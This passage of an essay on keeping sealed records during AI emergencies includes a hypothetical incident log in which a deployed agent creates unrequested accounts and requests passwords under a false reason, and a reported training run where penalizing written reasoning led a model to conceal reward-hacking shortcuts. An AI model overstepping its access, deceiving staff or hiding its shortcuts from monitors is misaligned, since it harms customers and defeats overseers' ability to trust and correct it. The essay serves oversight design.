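Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have evidence about individual employees that it can't publish, and the researchers have their own reputations to defend. The researchers' claim about a chilling effect is hard to check because nobody has published how often staff objected before and after the dismissals. Still, if colleagues believe the researchers' account, that is enough to affect what they say, even if the account is wrong.

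A sealed archive does not help an engineer who expects to lose her job within days. California gives whistleblowers some legal protection, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes, but most disagreement in a crisis meeting is not whistleblowing.

Two inexpensive rules would help. Before an investigation starts, the company should write down what its staff may tell the outside investigator, so that both sides can later check whether anyone broke the rule. If the company dismisses anyone within, say, a year of their taking part in an emergency decision, it should give an independent inspector its reasons in writing.

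### A combined record

Evidence from central banks, reactors and pandemics suggests combining a log, a partial recording and a sealed copy. A log-keeper with no other job would write timed entries that give each adviser's role, and keep the names on a separate list. The group would record its technical briefings, its calls to outsiders and the few minutes in which members state their final positions, but turn the recorder off while they argue. It would send an encrypted copy of everything off-site within an hour. This design is an inference from other settings, and people at an AI company may behave differently.

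Turning off the recorder is the most debatable of these rules. The Three Mile Island commissioners argued bluntly while being recorded, and a full recording would be more useful to an investigator. But the commissioners did not expect the recordings to be published early, and the Federal Reserve's improvised discussions became stiffer once members knew about the transcripts.

An executive could bully someone into dropping an objection while nothing is recording, so the log-keeper should stay in the room throughout. An option goes into the log if anyone still supports it when the group is ready to decide, and any member can insist on an entry at any time.

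### Forty-eight hours with a suspect model

Suppose a company has sold an AI agent that maintains software to 3,000 businesses, including 40 hospitals. Early on a Monday, its monitoring staff notice that the agent is doing something nobody asked for. The shortened log might look like this:

| Time | What the group knew | Advice | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 08:20 | Agent created unrequested user accounts at 3 customers (activity records: reliable). Cause unknown. | None yet. | On-call engineer paused it at those customers at 08:12. Easy to undo. |
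| Mon 10:05 | Same behavior at 11 customers (reliable, but only 60% of customers share activity records). | Safety lead: withdraw it everywhere; 30% chance that no outside attacker is behind this. Operations lead: don't; hospitals need it for staff rotas. | Incident lead removed its power to create accounts or use passwords at any customer. Stops the known behavior and keeps the rotas running. |
| Mon 16:10 | Agent asked staff at 2 customers for new passwords and gave a false reason (messages saved: reliable). No attacker found (search half finished). | Safety lead: now 60%. General counsel: treat this as a reportable incident. | Incident lead called the board's safety committee for 17:00. Full withdrawal needs its approval. |
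| Mon 17:25 | No change. | Operations lead: give hospitals 12 hours, because a sudden stop could leave wards short of staff. | Committee withdrew the agent at once, except at hospitals, which have until 21:00. They can print tonight's rotas by then. |
| Tue 02:30 | Agent off everywhere since 21:04. Late rotas at 2 hospitals, nobody harmed (by telephone: unconfirmed). | Engineer: start retraining tonight. Safety lead: keep an untouched copy first. | Night lead saved a copy of the model and its written reasoning. Retraining first could destroy evidence. |
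| Tue 14:15 | A rival's agent uses a similar training method (published paper: reliable). | Safety lead: warn the rival. General counsel: wait, because a warning could reveal trade secrets and invite lawsuits. | Incident lead warned the rival's security team but left out training details. Its customers may be at risk. |
| Wed 07:50 | Training may have rewarded the agent for finishing tasks without permission (one experiment: weak). Correction: 14 customers affected at Mon 10:05. | Operations lead: restore it for hospitals. Safety lead: wait for a second experiment. | Committee kept it off until the second experiment. Log-keeper left the original 11 legible. |

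The percentages show how unsure the safety lead was when the search for an attacker was half finished. That would protect her if an investigator later found that an attacker had planted hidden instructions in a customer's files.

The times matter legally. The general counsel called the incident reportable at 16:10 on Monday, so a 72-hour deadline would fall at 16:10 on Thursday. A regulator could argue that the company already knew enough at 10:05 that morning. Reporting by 10:05 on Thursday would avoid that argument but give the company six hours less to report. A less careful company might ask its log-keeper to keep the early entries vague so that the 72 hours started later. Sending each entry's hash to an outside timestamping service at least prevents anyone from secretly making an entry vaguer afterwards.

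The committee recorded its briefing at 17:00 and the final statements just before 17:25, but not the argument in between. Suppose that during the argument an engineer proposed leaving the agent running at one unsuspecting customer to see what it would do next, then dropped the idea when his colleagues objected. The proposal would have been the most important entry of the week if the committee had adopted it, but the log would omit it because nobody still supported it when the committee decided.

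The company keeps a working copy of the log for each new shift but does not control the sealed copy. The key to the sealed copy is split among five outside custodians, such as a university archive, a retired judge, an audit firm, a state archive and an archive abroad, and any three can open it. A government crisis group may want official custodians too, but it should give at least three of the five key shares to institutions that ministers can't instruct. The government then can't open the record alone, and the outsiders can still open it if the government refuses.

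### After 72 hours, one year and ten years

| When | Reader | What they can read | What stays closed to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | State agencies | What happened, when, and what the company did | Individual advice, names, recordings |
| 72 hours | Independent inspector | Everything | Nothing |
| One year | Public and other developers | Inspector's findings and a timeline | Names, recordings, technical annex |
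| Ten years | Public | Log, names and transcripts | Passages that are still dangerous, each with a written reason and a review date |

The inspector should start within days because computer evidence disappears quickly and the model may change. Illinois's ban on financial ties between auditors and developers would make sense for inspectors too, since a firm that hopes for more work from the company may soften its findings. The inspector should also be free to interview the operations lead and the safety lead without their managers present.

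The choice of ten years is a judgment, but with the invented numbers used earlier for an adviser's benefit, loss and discount rate, that delay is long enough for advisers to speak if they think the chance of immediate opening is below about 23%. The custodians could keep junior staff's names closed for longer.

A government group could use the same timetable for its own discussions. The group will depend heavily on what the company tells it, so its log should separate the company's claims from facts that officials have checked. California lets its officials share incident reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, and a report may pass through several offices before it reaches the decision-makers. The mistaken evacuation advice at Three Mile Island came partly from a radiation figure that nobody had checked.

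### Where the rules could fail

**Trade secrets.** The log can record the reasons for a decision without describing how the company trains its models. An entry can refer to "technical annex 3", which has its own key. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that Illinois must likewise leave out of its own report on incidents anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or security. But a company can call almost anything a trade secret, including an embarrassing estimate, so the inspector should approve every redaction. The public version should give a reason for each one, because even a single blacked-out name can look sinister, as Germany's public health agency learned.

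Some passages in the record could teach an attacker how to make an agent misbehave. Others would reveal which kinds of misbehavior the company's monitoring catches and misses. Developers train new models on published text, so a future model could learn these details too. These passages should go in a technical annex with no automatic release date. The record's custodians can review the annex every few years with an expert who has no stake in the company.

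Company lawyers will object most strongly that candid records could be used against the company in lawsuits. SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a log could prove that a developer had made one. It could also help an injured customer show negligence. But avoiding records also carries legal risks. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats for an antitrust case, after letting staff decide whether to turn off automatic deletion.

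US law on cockpit recordings is a better compromise. Someone suing over a crash can't normally obtain the parts that investigators haven't published, but a judge can listen to them privately and release them to the parties if a fair trial would be impossible without them. Legislators could protect recordings and sealed logs of AI emergencies in the same way. Until they do, a company should tell its advisers plainly that a court may open the record, and keep legal advice in a separate file so that disclosing the log doesn't expose it.

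If eight people each spend two minutes checking each of 12 log entries, they use a little over three hours of combined time. That is about 2.5% of their working time if each works 16 hours during the two days. The log-keeper's wages are an added cost. The main danger is waiting for an entry before acting. In the example, the on-call engineer paused the agent first and the log-keeper recorded it eight minutes later, which is the right order for any step that is easy to undo.

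A body that controls its own archive can destroy or rewrite the record. Outside custodians and timestamps make that hard, but they can't prevent the group from holding its real discussion at somebody's house. A company could also claim, as officials in Scotland and Japan did, that a particular group was only advisory, so the rule should cover any group that receives urgent information and whose advice the decision-maker usually follows. The inspector can also compare the log with door records, calendars and the times at which engineers changed the system. If staff withdrew a model at 17:15 and the log contains no discussion before 17:10, somebody should have to explain why. These checks catch clumsy evasion, but a determined chief executive with loyal colleagues could still get around them.

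### Whether fast progress calls for shorter delays

The next developer to face an emergency may need the lessons much sooner than a year from now. If emergencies of this kind occur once a year on average across the industry, the formula used earlier for banking crises gives a 63% chance of another within a year and an 8% chance within 30 days. If the inspector's first findings took a year, they would therefore often come after the next emergency.

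In the Hugging Face investigation, METR, an outside group, published its report within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure, so a first technical report after 30 to 60 days seems realistic. It could describe the fault and how to look for it, and leave the harder questions about who should have acted sooner for the one-year report.

The case for releasing names and transcripts sooner is much weaker. A two-year-old model may have little commercial value, so the trade secrets in its record lose value quickly. But the engineers will still have decades of work ahead, perhaps at one of a few rival companies whose managers would read the transcript. If the delay fell from ten years to two, the discounted harm to the adviser in the earlier example would rise from 0.07 to 0.16. That exceeds his 0.10 benefit from speaking, so he would stay silent.

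A serious objection to sealing the record until a fixed date is that it may be opened too late to affect anything. If AI changes society greatly within ten years, the people who made a bad decision may have far more power by the time the public can read about it. One response is to open part of the record after certain events, without waiting for the date. If a second emergency resembles the first, the inspector could immediately show the new decision-makers the old log with the names removed. A judge could also release more if the inspector found that the company had misled the public. Advisers would need to know about both exceptions before they spoke.

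### AI systems that take notes or give advice

A company facing an AI emergency will probably have AI systems in the meeting, so the first precaution is to keep the suspect model away from the record. If the same model transcribes meetings, summarizes messages or maintains the company's servers, it could read the committee's plans or alter the log. Having a person take the minutes in a numbered notebook avoids this problem. The next best choice is a separate system with no connection to the suspect model.

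When a group takes advice from a model, the log should include the model's exact version, the question, the documents supplied and the full answer. The question matters because models often lean toward the opinion it implies. "Is it safe to leave the agent running?" may get a different answer from "Should we withdraw the agent?" An entry that records only "AI analysis supported option (b)" hides the question's influence and makes it easier for everyone present to blame the model later.

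Members may also try out ideas on a chatbot before raising them with colleagues. This can let them drop a foolish idea without embarrassment, but it creates a detailed record on a company's servers. The group should decide beforehand whether to preserve such chats, and tell its members what it decided.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can easily spoil this seemingly ideal record of deliberation, as a mistake at Google shows. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly, to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the results, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

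During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it left out of its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The model would have left about 46 of them unmentioned, up from 11, while the number it admitted fell only from 89 to 80. It still disclosed most of its shortcuts, perhaps in fewer words. But someone who counted only the words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half when it had become more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example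 of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

This resembles the chilling effect in people, as when the watched students in Zurich hid that they were guessing. In both cases the penalty changed the record more than the underlying behavior.

The causes differ, though, because an adviser keeps quiet after imagining a future reader, while training repeatedly adjusted the model toward whatever escaped the penalty, with no need for it to imagine anyone. A release delay therefore has no obvious value for a model. It has no career for the delay to protect, and a developer can read its reasoning the same day without affecting what it writes, provided nobody uses what they read to train it. People are harder to reassure, since the mere possibility that somebody will use their words against them may affect what they say.

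Another difference is that a model's written reasoning is easier to mistake for its actual thinking than a person's minutes are. The written reasoning may leave out a lot, even without a penalty. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence of steps. The more a model reasons this way, the less an investigator can learn from its written steps.

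In the 48-hour example, the night lead was right to save the agent's written reasoning along with the model. The inspector should treat the reasoning as a witness statement and check it against what the agent did. If the agent wrote that it needed the passwords to finish a repair, the activity records would show whether there was anything to repair.
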